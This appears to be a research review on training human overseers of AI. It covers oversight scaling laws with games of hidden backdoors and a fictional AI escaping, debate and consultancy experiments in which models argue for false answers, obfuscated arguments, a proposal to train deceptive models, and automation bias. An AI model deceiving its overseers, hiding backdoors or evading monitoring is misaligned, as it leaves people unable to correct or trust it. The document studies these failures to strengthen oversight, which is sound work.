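The grandmasters' comments suggest that such a plan is easier to appreciate than to find. Schut and colleagues report that the players seemed to understand AlphaZero's plans once they had seen them, and that one player called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But the players saw only the lines AlphaZero preferred, so their praise doesn't show they could have told a good plan from a plausible bad one.

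A program's reasoning may become harder for people to follow as it processes a position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. If its later calculations don't correspond to human concepts, a player who knows all the usual principles may still be unable to tell why a move is good.

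Skill at playing chess may not carry over to working with a chess engine. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people in ordinary tournaments, in tournaments between engines and in "centaur" tournaments, where a person and an engine play as a team. It concluded that adopting AI made the players' traditional skills obsolete. Centaur players have to decide when to trust the engine, which is closer to an overseer's job than playing alone is. Training people to play better chess may therefore be the wrong way to train them to judge an engine's moves.

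A simple, direct test would be to show players pairs of plausible moves, one of them the program's choice, and ask which is better, before and after some months of engine review. If players improved more at picking the better move than at finding moves themselves, that would be good reason to expect coaching to help overseers more than it has helped players.

### Treating oversight as a rated game

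An overseer can catch a model misbehaving without playing as well as the model does, so the rating gap that matters is the one in oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control or detect deception and a "Houdini" tries to evade the Guard. Each model received separate Elo ratings for the two roles, and the formula used in chess gives the Guard's chance of winning from the difference between its rating and the Houdini's.

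Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. They assume that a player's rating in a game is flat until general ability reaches the minimum needed to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when the player can't get any better. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. Checking a finished sudoku is similar, because a careful person can do it perfectly and a cleverer opponent can't hide a repeated digit. Coaching could close the gap completely and permanently on oversight tasks that have a ceiling people can reach.

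The results from the four games they tested were less encouraging. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Picks the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
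| Wargames | Stops a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is hardly better than the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. All four estimates assume a chain of models with the best possible number of links, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one.

In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers did better because their backdoors worked more often, but the backdoors that worked were no harder to detect.

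In these terms, coaching would raise a person's rating as a Guard without changing their general ability. An extra 100 points raises a Guard's chance of success from 50% to 64%, or from 10% to about 16%, but adds only one percentage point for a Guard who starts 750 points behind. So coaching should help most when overseers are already nearly a match for the model at catching it.

Engels and colleagues tested only language models, so the number of points coaching can add is unknown. They also told the Houdinis to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. Their curves are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of oversight task than for predicting how a trained person would do.

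### Work that no program can score

For most of the work that overseers judge, such as research plans or policy advice, no program gives a score that people have good reason to trust. A model can score the work, but there is no clear outcome, like a won game, to check the score against, and models tend to favour their own answers.

This method of review is also hard for overseers to copy. A Go player gets 15 scored decisions from the opening of a single game and can go straight to the worst one. An overseer who approved a research plan may learn months later that the project failed, without learning which of the plan's steps was at fault. Working that out takes the same judgment that the review is supposed to train. It would still make sense to study the most harmful known mistakes first, but somebody would have to estimate how much harm each one did.

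Go professionals had strong incentives, studied their games together and practised for most of their lives, yet the quality of their opening play barely changed for many years before 2016, until they could check their moves against superhuman programs. Overseers who can only compare notes with colleagues may stop improving in the same way. But the professionals were building on centuries of shared knowledge, and people who have just started judging a model's work probably have much more left to learn from one another.

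## Can practised judges see through an expert who argues for a false answer?

A language model can argue for a wrong answer, unlike a Go program, which shows players the move it rates highest but never argues for a bad one. The overseer then has to judge whether the model's argument is right, even though the model has more knowledge of the subject.

Researchers study this situation in two formats. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, the judge hears only one expert, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is false half the time. Consultancy is a harsh version of ordinary oversight, where one person reads one model's answer and nobody points out what it omits.

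### Stories the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate and consultancy at New York University with 19 people, who served as experts and as judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The researchers collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. People played the experts in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 played them in the other 163 sessions.

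Each session was about a science-fiction story that the experts could read and the judge could not. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge saw the right answer beside the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge helped very little because the stories were invented, so judges nearly always started by giving each answer close to a 50% chance of being right. Experts could support their claims with short, verified quotations, and an average debate between people revealed 3.5% of the story.

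After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Putting 99% on the right answer scores almost 0, but putting 99% on the wrong one scores −6.6. Judges therefore score best on average by reporting their real confidence. For example, a judge who is really 80% sure will average −0.72 by saying 80% and −1.34 by saying 99%. Judges were paid by the hour regardless of score, but a leaderboard ranked them by their averages.

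After each session, all the participants saw the right answer, and the judge wrote down why they had got it right or wrong. The group later began meeting regularly to review sessions that had gone badly. The coaching consisted entirely of these steps.

### How often the judges were deceived

Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people and 74% of the consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as right. If the starting point is 50%, the debates closed 80% of the gap to that ceiling and the consultancies 56%. These gains come from hearing the experts and don't measure how much coaching added.

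Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, even though the judges were practised, had argued for false answers themselves and knew that the consultant was lying half the time.

One question from the study shows how a consultant can mislead a judge. In *The Cool War*, a Russian spy sells small arms to some Cubans, and the judge had to decide whether the spy wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans or to take the blame for his own schemes. In the debate, the dishonest side quoted the spy as saying "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. The honest side later quoted a passage in which the spy leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant used the first quotation to argue for the wrong answer, and the judge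 got it wrong because there was no opponent to bring up the invoice.

GPT-4 was much worse than the human consultants at deceiving judges. Judges were right in 87% of its dishonest consultancies but only 74% of its honest ones, perhaps because a clumsy lie makes it clear which answer is false. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results with human consultants are probably a better guide to what overseers face now.

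Judges were overconfident, which lowered their scores but does not show in their accuracy figures. They averaged −0.89 in debates between people but −1.24 in consultancies, where they would have done better to say 50% and stop at once. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of the consultancy figure. Before that penalty, a judge who was right 74% of the time and always said 74% would have averaged −0.83, compared with about −1.04 for the real judges. The real judges scored lower because they were too confident when they were wrong. Even in debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

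### Which mistakes could practice fix?

Michael and colleagues read every session between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged what went wrong, often using several tags per session. The table gives the main results. Its last column is an inference about what practice at judging could change.

| What went wrong | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies | Could practice fix it? |
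|---|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% | Probably |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | Partly |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | Yes |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% | Probably |
| Judge relied on an expert's superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% | Probably |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% | Yes |
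| Honest expert failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% | No |
| Honest expert didn't answer the other side | 21% | 0% | No |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% | Only partly |

The percentages correspond to 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so a single session moves a figure by about four points.

Stopping too early is the easiest mistake to fix. It contributed to eight of the debates that judges got wrong, a third of the total. If the judges had continued and got all eight right, their accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, most of the way to the ceiling. That is an upper bound, because some of those debates had other problems too. Fixing this mistake also may not require coaching. Michael and colleagues suggest that requiring judges to wait one more round would prevent it.

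Inattention and overconfidence look more like habits that feedback could correct. A judge who rereads a lost debate will find the argument they missed, and one who keeps losing points on judgments made with 99% confidence has good reason to say 85% next time. But these judges had such feedback for months and were still overconfident in the judgments they were most sure of.

In consultancies, the most common problem was evidence that the judge never saw. If training had prevented every other kind of mistake, accuracy would still have been only about 86%. Judges learned some ways to get at hidden evidence, such as asking for the text around a quotation or describing the opposite version of events and making the consultant refute it, and careful questioning sometimes worked. But a consultant who knows the whole story can choose what to leave out, and a judge who gets nothing useful can't tell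 whether the consultant is hiding something.

### Did feedback make them better?

Michael and colleagues showed every judge the right answer after every session because they wanted to see how well debate works when judges are as good as possible. Without some judges who never saw the answers, the experiment can't show how much this feedback contributed.

They also don't report, in the main text or the appendices, whether judges did better in later sessions than in early ones. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because the people judging were also practising as experts. At the review meetings, judges discussed how to question a consultant while consultants discussed how to withstand the questions. If both sides improved at the same rate, accuracy would have stayed level even though the judges were learning. Consultancies also began only in June, and GPT-4 joined in July, which complicates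 the comparison further. The researchers have released their data, so analysing the human debates in date order would be an easy first step.

Accuracy varied considerably between judges. The two best judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck may explain some of this. If the two judged 18 debates each, a judge whose true accuracy was 84% would have had about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and many judges had the chance to get one.

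### Judges who trained on easy questions

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave judges feedback only at the start. They hired 30 people, who each judged 24 practice questions in a week and saw the right answer after each one. The practice questions were easy and about magazine articles, while the later questions were hard and about stories of the kind Michael and colleagues used. Overseers would have to make a similar move from easy questions to hard ones.

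In the second week, the judges worked through 24 hard questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then cut the group to 21 by dropping those who disagreed most with the other judges or wrote poor explanations. They deliberately ignored accuracy, because anyone selecting overseers for questions beyond human knowledge would have to do without it. They later found that agreement and accuracy ranked the judges in much the same order. This is encouraging, but it presumably holds only while most judges are right, because the same method would remove the best judges on questions that mislead the majority.

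The researchers had also shown judges a score that rewarded honest probabilities, much like the one in the earlier experiment. Many judges found it confusing and concluded that they should always claim maximum confidence, so a scoring rule can evidently make calibration worse if people misunderstand it. The researchers dropped the score and had everyone play a calibration game for an hour or two instead.

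In the final test, with GPT-4 Turbo as the experts, the judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw the questions without any arguments scored 60%. Khan and colleagues' judges therefore did at least as well as the judges who got feedback throughout Michael and colleagues' experiment, although the comparison is loose because the experts were different. There is also no sign that practice without feedback helped much. Accuracy on finished debate transcripts had ranged from 86% to 92% over the preceding weeks, so the final 88% was towards the lower end. However, the questions and models kept changing, which could have hidden a modest improvement.

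The judges differed more from one another in consultancies than in debates, and they differed by far the most when the consultant argued for a false answer. Seeing through a dishonest consultant may be a skill that some people have and others could learn. But each judge faced only about 11 such consultancies in the test, so chance could also have produced wide differences.

The errors left less for training to fix than those in the earlier experiment. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, judges had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant, and in only 14% had they been too trusting. In 67% of the debates judged wrongly, the honest model had chosen its quotations badly. Pooling several judges' verdicts on the same question raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, far more than one would expect from further coaching, but it multiplies the number of people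 needed.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, using language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If the same is true of people, an overseer who hears from only one model will have to keep improving as models become more persuasive to stay at the same accuracy.

### Claims on which judges already had a view

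*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often have settled opinions, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views of the disease and half held sceptical ones. Before three rounds with GPT-4o as the expert or experts, and again afterwards, the judges said whether a claim was true.

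Judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in debates and fell from 61% to 60% in consultancies. Judges with mainstream views benefited most from seeing both sides argued, scoring 71% after debates and 56% after consultancies. Sceptics scored 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Dishonest consultants lowered judges' accuracy more than the consultancy average suggests. Rahman and colleagues' counts imply that accuracy fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant argued for the false answer. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it. Correct consultants were more persuasive, persuading 75% of the judges who started with the wrong answer, so judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad.

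Michael and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time against dishonest human consultants, far above that 37%. Practice may partly explain the gap, since these judges were mostly trained debaters who got constant feedback, while Rahman and colleagues recruited people online based on their beliefs. But the subject and the experts also differed, and a judge who starts with the right answer can be talked out of it.

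Language models used in the ordinary way were right about these debates 69.8% of the time, practically the same as uncoached people. When the researchers gave the models better instructions, asking them to judge as if they were people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, they reached 78.5%, some way ahead of the uncoached people.

### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

In all these experiments, a judge could in principle settle the question by seeing the right evidence. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a kind of false argument, which they call an obfuscated argument, for which there may be no such evidence. They ran debates on physics questions with counterintuitive answers between people, several of whom took part many times. Whenever the dishonest side found a trick, such as evading questions or changing the meaning of a word halfway through, the researchers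 changed the rules to stop it, but they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument in which nearly all the steps are correct but at least one is false, which is enough to make the conclusion false. Neither debater knows which step is false, so the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two situations apart.

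Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a number so large that nobody has found its factors, although a mathematical test proves that it has some. A dishonest debater argues that it has none, because it has no prime factor below a certain value and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this simple argument, but not through the physics arguments they collected.

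Checking a sample of the steps helps little. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten at random. The chance of finding the false one is 5%. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as in a sound argument. A judge who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should be about 51% confident after seeing ten correct steps.

Coaches have little useful feedback to give here, because the ground truth would show the judge that the conclusion was false, but not where the argument failed.

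Practice is unlikely to make judges precise enough to assess even the honest arguments in these debates. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of individual steps, sometimes when the debaters disagreed only about whether a step was practically certain or 96% likely. A person would make about one mistake in every 100 judgments at 99% accuracy and four at 96%, so it would take several hundred judgments with feedback to tell which level they had reached.

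This problem threatens one of the main attractions of debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, one of Michael's co-authors, describes the hope that people will fully understand why an answer is correct and have little need to defer to the model. If the only available argument is too long to check, they will have to defer or decline to decide.

Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their judges could ask questions and see quotations from the story, and a few passages were often enough to settle the debate. They suggest that a judge who can't settle a debate should at least report low confidence. Coaching could help judges do this, because it is easier to recognise that an argument is too long to assess than to find its fault. The overseer would still not know the answer, but would be less likely to approve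 a false one.

### Practising against models trained to mislead

If judges learn by facing dishonest experts, they might learn more from experts who are better at deceiving them. Tom Davidson proposes a similar idea in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). Researchers would train a model, in a secure setting, to convince people of both true and false statements whose truth the researchers already know. A second model would study how the first had misled people, and overseers would learn to recognise those methods. Researchers would repeat the process with each new generation of models, so that overseers had seen its methods before it could use them at work.

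Ideally, Davidson would test the model's actual overseers on statements close to those they normally judge, without their knowing that deception was more likely than usual. What they learned would then be more likely to carry over to their jobs. He would also train narrow models to detect the same methods and warn the overseer, and have people check a sample of the warnings.

He doesn't expect the approach to work for superintelligent models, and he points out that people may be unable to understand some forms of manipulation. Once in use, a model might also mislead people in ways it never did in testing. Obfuscated arguments are particularly difficult because an overseer may know the method and still be unable to tell whether a given argument uses it. The proposal is plausible but included no experimental results. The review meetings in Michael and colleagues' experiment were a small-scale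 version of the idea, but nobody measured their effect.

A more serious objection is that anything that teaches overseers how a model misleads people could also teach a fraudster or a propagandist to do it. Davidson lists this among the drawbacks and warns that powerful methods might leak before any defences were in place. The risk grows with the number of people trained, because it is hard to teach someone to recognise a method without revealing that it works. If models did the detection instead, fewer people would know the methods, but overseers would learn much less and would have to trust another model's warnings. It would be safer to start with misleading arguments already familiar from logic textbooks, and to find out whether practice on those helps before training a model to discover new ones.

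## Do trained people still accept a model's wrong answers?

The consultants in those experiments argued for a false answer half the time, and the judges knew it. A model in ordinary use is usually right far more often, and its wrong answers tend to look much like its right ones. People may therefore accept false answers even when no one is trying to mislead them.

Two well-known tendencies make this more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for information that supports what we already believe and to give it more weight. Automation bias can set off confirmation bias, because an overseer who assumes the model is right will probably check its answer in a way that favours that assumption. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that people are more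 likely to defer inappropriately when they believe a system knows more than they do, and a model's good record gives them strong reason to believe this. Their argument is plausible, but their experiments didn't vary how often the model was right.

Some deference is sensible. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an overseer working alone correctly judges 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the overseer will flag 70 of the 100 wrong ones and 270 of the 900 right ones. The model is right on 79% of the flagged answers, so an overseer with nothing else to go on should accept them anyway. If the model were right only 60% of the time, the overseer should reject the flagged answers. Overseers are biased when they ignore evidence strong enough to outweigh the model's record, or don't look for any. Simply making them more suspicious could make their judgments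 less accurate.

### Radiologists with an unreliable assistant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

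| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, and wrong suggestions still misled them on many cases. They resisted much better than the less experienced groups, but there were only five of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm, because it is measured against mammograms read with right suggestions, which presumably helped the radiologists. The published comparison doesn't include mammograms read without any suggestion.

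*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, that it made errors far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but a poor guide to how often it does so at work.

In another experiment in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases both with and without an AI system's prompts. On the cancers that the system missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find, even though the system had made no false claim.

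Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Warning overseers only about AI may therefore miss part of the problem, which is how people take advice when they are unsure.

Dratsch and colleagues' experiment began with ten correct suggestions from the system, and participants learned from them to trust it. Overseers could easily learn the same trust from a course that has them practice on a random sample of a good model's outputs.

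### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had training in overseeing AI, which years of reading mammograms do not provide. They had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

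Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set had errors in only three. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

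The course clearly didn't keep the physicians from accepting some of the model's wrong answers. But all of them had taken it, so, as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether training helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. A course on critical evaluation is also not the same as coaching.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average verdict of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain for very little effort, but it depends on the other models not making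 the same mistake, and it shifts some of the physicians' deference from ChatGPT-5.1 to those models.

People can agree with a wrong answer without deferring to it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors carry out 260 difficult simulated consultations. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in all of them, but the doctors could see the suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). But the matches without visible suggestions show that a hard case can mislead a doctor and a model in the same way. Without this comparison, all the agreement would look like deference. Seeing the suggestions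 helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the doctors had a right diagnosis among their top three from 62% to 75%. The researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI system's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. Overseers who can answer a question themselves should probably do so before they look at the model's answer.

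### Checking answers in an unfamiliar subject

Forming a judgment first is less useful to people who have no idea what the answer is. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

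In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, giving a probability for each answer before and after questioning GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to check for contradictions. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have done significantly better, at 75%, if they had always accepted the model's direct answer.

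Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Skilled questioning therefore corrected about one in five of the wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

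Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which fits with debate's advantage over consultancy. But their overall accuracy (73%) was not significantly better than that of participants who hadn't read the arguments (69%).

The second study gave people far more opportunity to check the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before deciding. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

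The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Despite their research, they did about as well as someone who accepted every answer unread. The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a non-expert in a productive direction.

More worryingly, people were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. That would be a mistake, because most of the claims in a wrong answer can be true. Suppose that 95% of the claims in right answers are true, compared with 85% of those in wrong answers. If an overseer starts out 75% confident, confirming one claim should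 raise their confidence only to 77%, while finding one false claim should lower it to 50%. Coaching could teach people to look for the claim most likely to be false.

It is less certain that confirmation bias was the cause. On a hard question, the evidence online may be misleading enough to fool someone with no prior opinion. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the model's answers, and they were right 73% of the time, much like everyone else. But their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The model's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. This is only weak evidence, because there were just ten people in this group and they weren't randomly assigned to work alone.

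The freelancers were instructed to go straight from one question to the next, with no step for learning the right answer. They had plenty of practice but no coaching, and the study doesn't show whether feedback would have made them more sceptical in their research.

### Where earlier gains came from

A 2022 experiment by Sam Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. If they did this by detecting the model's errors, it would be very good news for oversight.

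Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which would beat both the person and the model working alone without anyone evaluating an argument. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that test factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

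The evidence is indirect, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear in the experiment's other task, reading comprehension, where people and the model also did better together. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that human knowledge the model lacked probably contributed.

If they are right, the advantage will shrink as models learn more. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is right 70% of the time on both groups of questions, the person raises accuracy by 6 percentage points. If it is right 98% of the time, the gain is 0.4 points, and even less if the model's remaining errors are mostly on questions the person can't answer.

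Broader research points the same way, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although this was no longer so when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The combination tended to lose accuracy on decisions and do better at creating content. It typically beat both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as will increasingly be the case for overseers of capable models.

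Accepting a model's wrong answers is only one way people can do worse than the model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little from the model, but they would have done much better by accepting its answers.

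### Teaching people where a model fails

Ideally, overseers would know in advance which answers to doubt. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag tried to teach this with a method close to the coaching loop. Participants answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. For each question, they could answer themselves or press a button to let an AI system answer for them.

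The researchers simulated the AI system so they would know exactly where it failed. They sorted the questions into 11 topics and made the system either always right or always wrong on each topic. They used an algorithm to choose nine teaching examples, assuming that people decide whether to rely on the system by recalling similar past cases, and fall back on their existing habits when they recall none. At each step, the algorithm picked the example, and the range of similar questions around it, that would most reduce such a person's mistakes.

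The lesson on each example had four parts.

1. The participant answered the question or left it to the AI system.
2. The participant saw the right answer and the system's answer.
3. The participant saw two contrasting examples, which showed how far the lesson applied, and a list of words typical of the topic.
4. The participant wrote a rule, such as that the AI is bad at questions about chemistry and flowers.

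Participants then answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their own rules on the screen. The system was wrong on eight of these.

Of the 50 people taught this way, 25 wrote rules that correctly described where the system failed. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote rules that made no sense. When the researchers taught another 50 people with examples chosen by an older method and no contrasting examples, only 14 wrote correct rules.

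The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 on a scale that gives partial credit for partly right answers, practically the same as an untaught group (57.6). However, the untaught group could see the system's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the taught group had to rely on what they had learned. People who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8, and those who didn't scored 53.5. Some of that difference may reflect that careful people are better at both tasks.

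Even the people with accurate rules often failed to follow them. If they had let the system answer only on topics where it was always right, they would have scored 100 on those questions, but they scored 53.4. Knowing where a model fails and acting on that knowledge at the right moment seem to be separate skills, so a course for overseers would need to include practice in the second as well.

Participants couldn't see the system's answers during the test, so the experiment can't show whether such lessons would help people resist a persuasive wrong answer in front of them. The system was also simulated, and real models' errors follow less clear patterns. Mozannar and colleagues simulated it because they had first examined one of the best systems then available for these questions and found only a few small areas where it reliably failed. As a model improves, its errors may have fewer patterns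 for people to learn.

### How many right answers can an overseer afford to overrule?

An overseer who replaces some of the model's answers will correct some errors and spoil some right answers. If the model's accuracy is a, the overseer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrules a share f of its right answers, then

final accuracy = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

The overseer improves on the model only if

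f < c × (1 − a) / a

Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and the overseer corrects 60% of its errors. In 1,000 answers, the overseer corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but changing 30 of the 950 right answers (about 3.2%) to wrong ones would cancel that gain. If the model is right 99% of the time, the overseer corrects only six errors and can spoil at most six of the 990 right answers (about 0.6%) without lowering overall accuracy.

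The people in these experiments were far less careful than that. The table applies the formula to the radiologists' results on the 40 mammograms that included wrong suggestions, and to Recchia and colleagues' first study. The "limit" is the largest share of right answers that each group could have lost without doing worse than the AI.

| Group | AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Limit | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
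|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 70% | 20% | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 70% | 25% | 11% | 19% | 64% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 70% | 46% | 20% | 18% | 71% |
| People questioning GPT-3.5 | 75% | 38% | 13% | 18% | 71% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than someone who accepted every suggestion would have, and only slightly. When the suggestion was right, all four groups still answered wrongly about a fifth of the time. An overseer who did the same with a model that is right 95% of the time would lower accuracy to 81%, even after correcting all of the model's errors.

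For an overseer of a very accurate model, learning to catch more errors helps less than learning to leave right answers alone. If the model is right 99% of the time, an overseer who corrects 60% of its errors can wrongly overrule about 0.6% of its right answers before doing more harm than good. Correcting every error raises that limit to only about 1%. Feedback improved people's calibration when they were learning to recognise machine-written text. Similar gains would be valuable here, because a well-calibrated overseer can choose to overrule the model only when very sure.

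The limit is less strict when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than spoiling a right one. If it does ten times as much harm, the overseer of the 99% model can overrule about 6% of right answers before the harm outweighs the benefit. False alarms also do much less harm if the overseer sends doubtful answers to a second person instead of replacing them.

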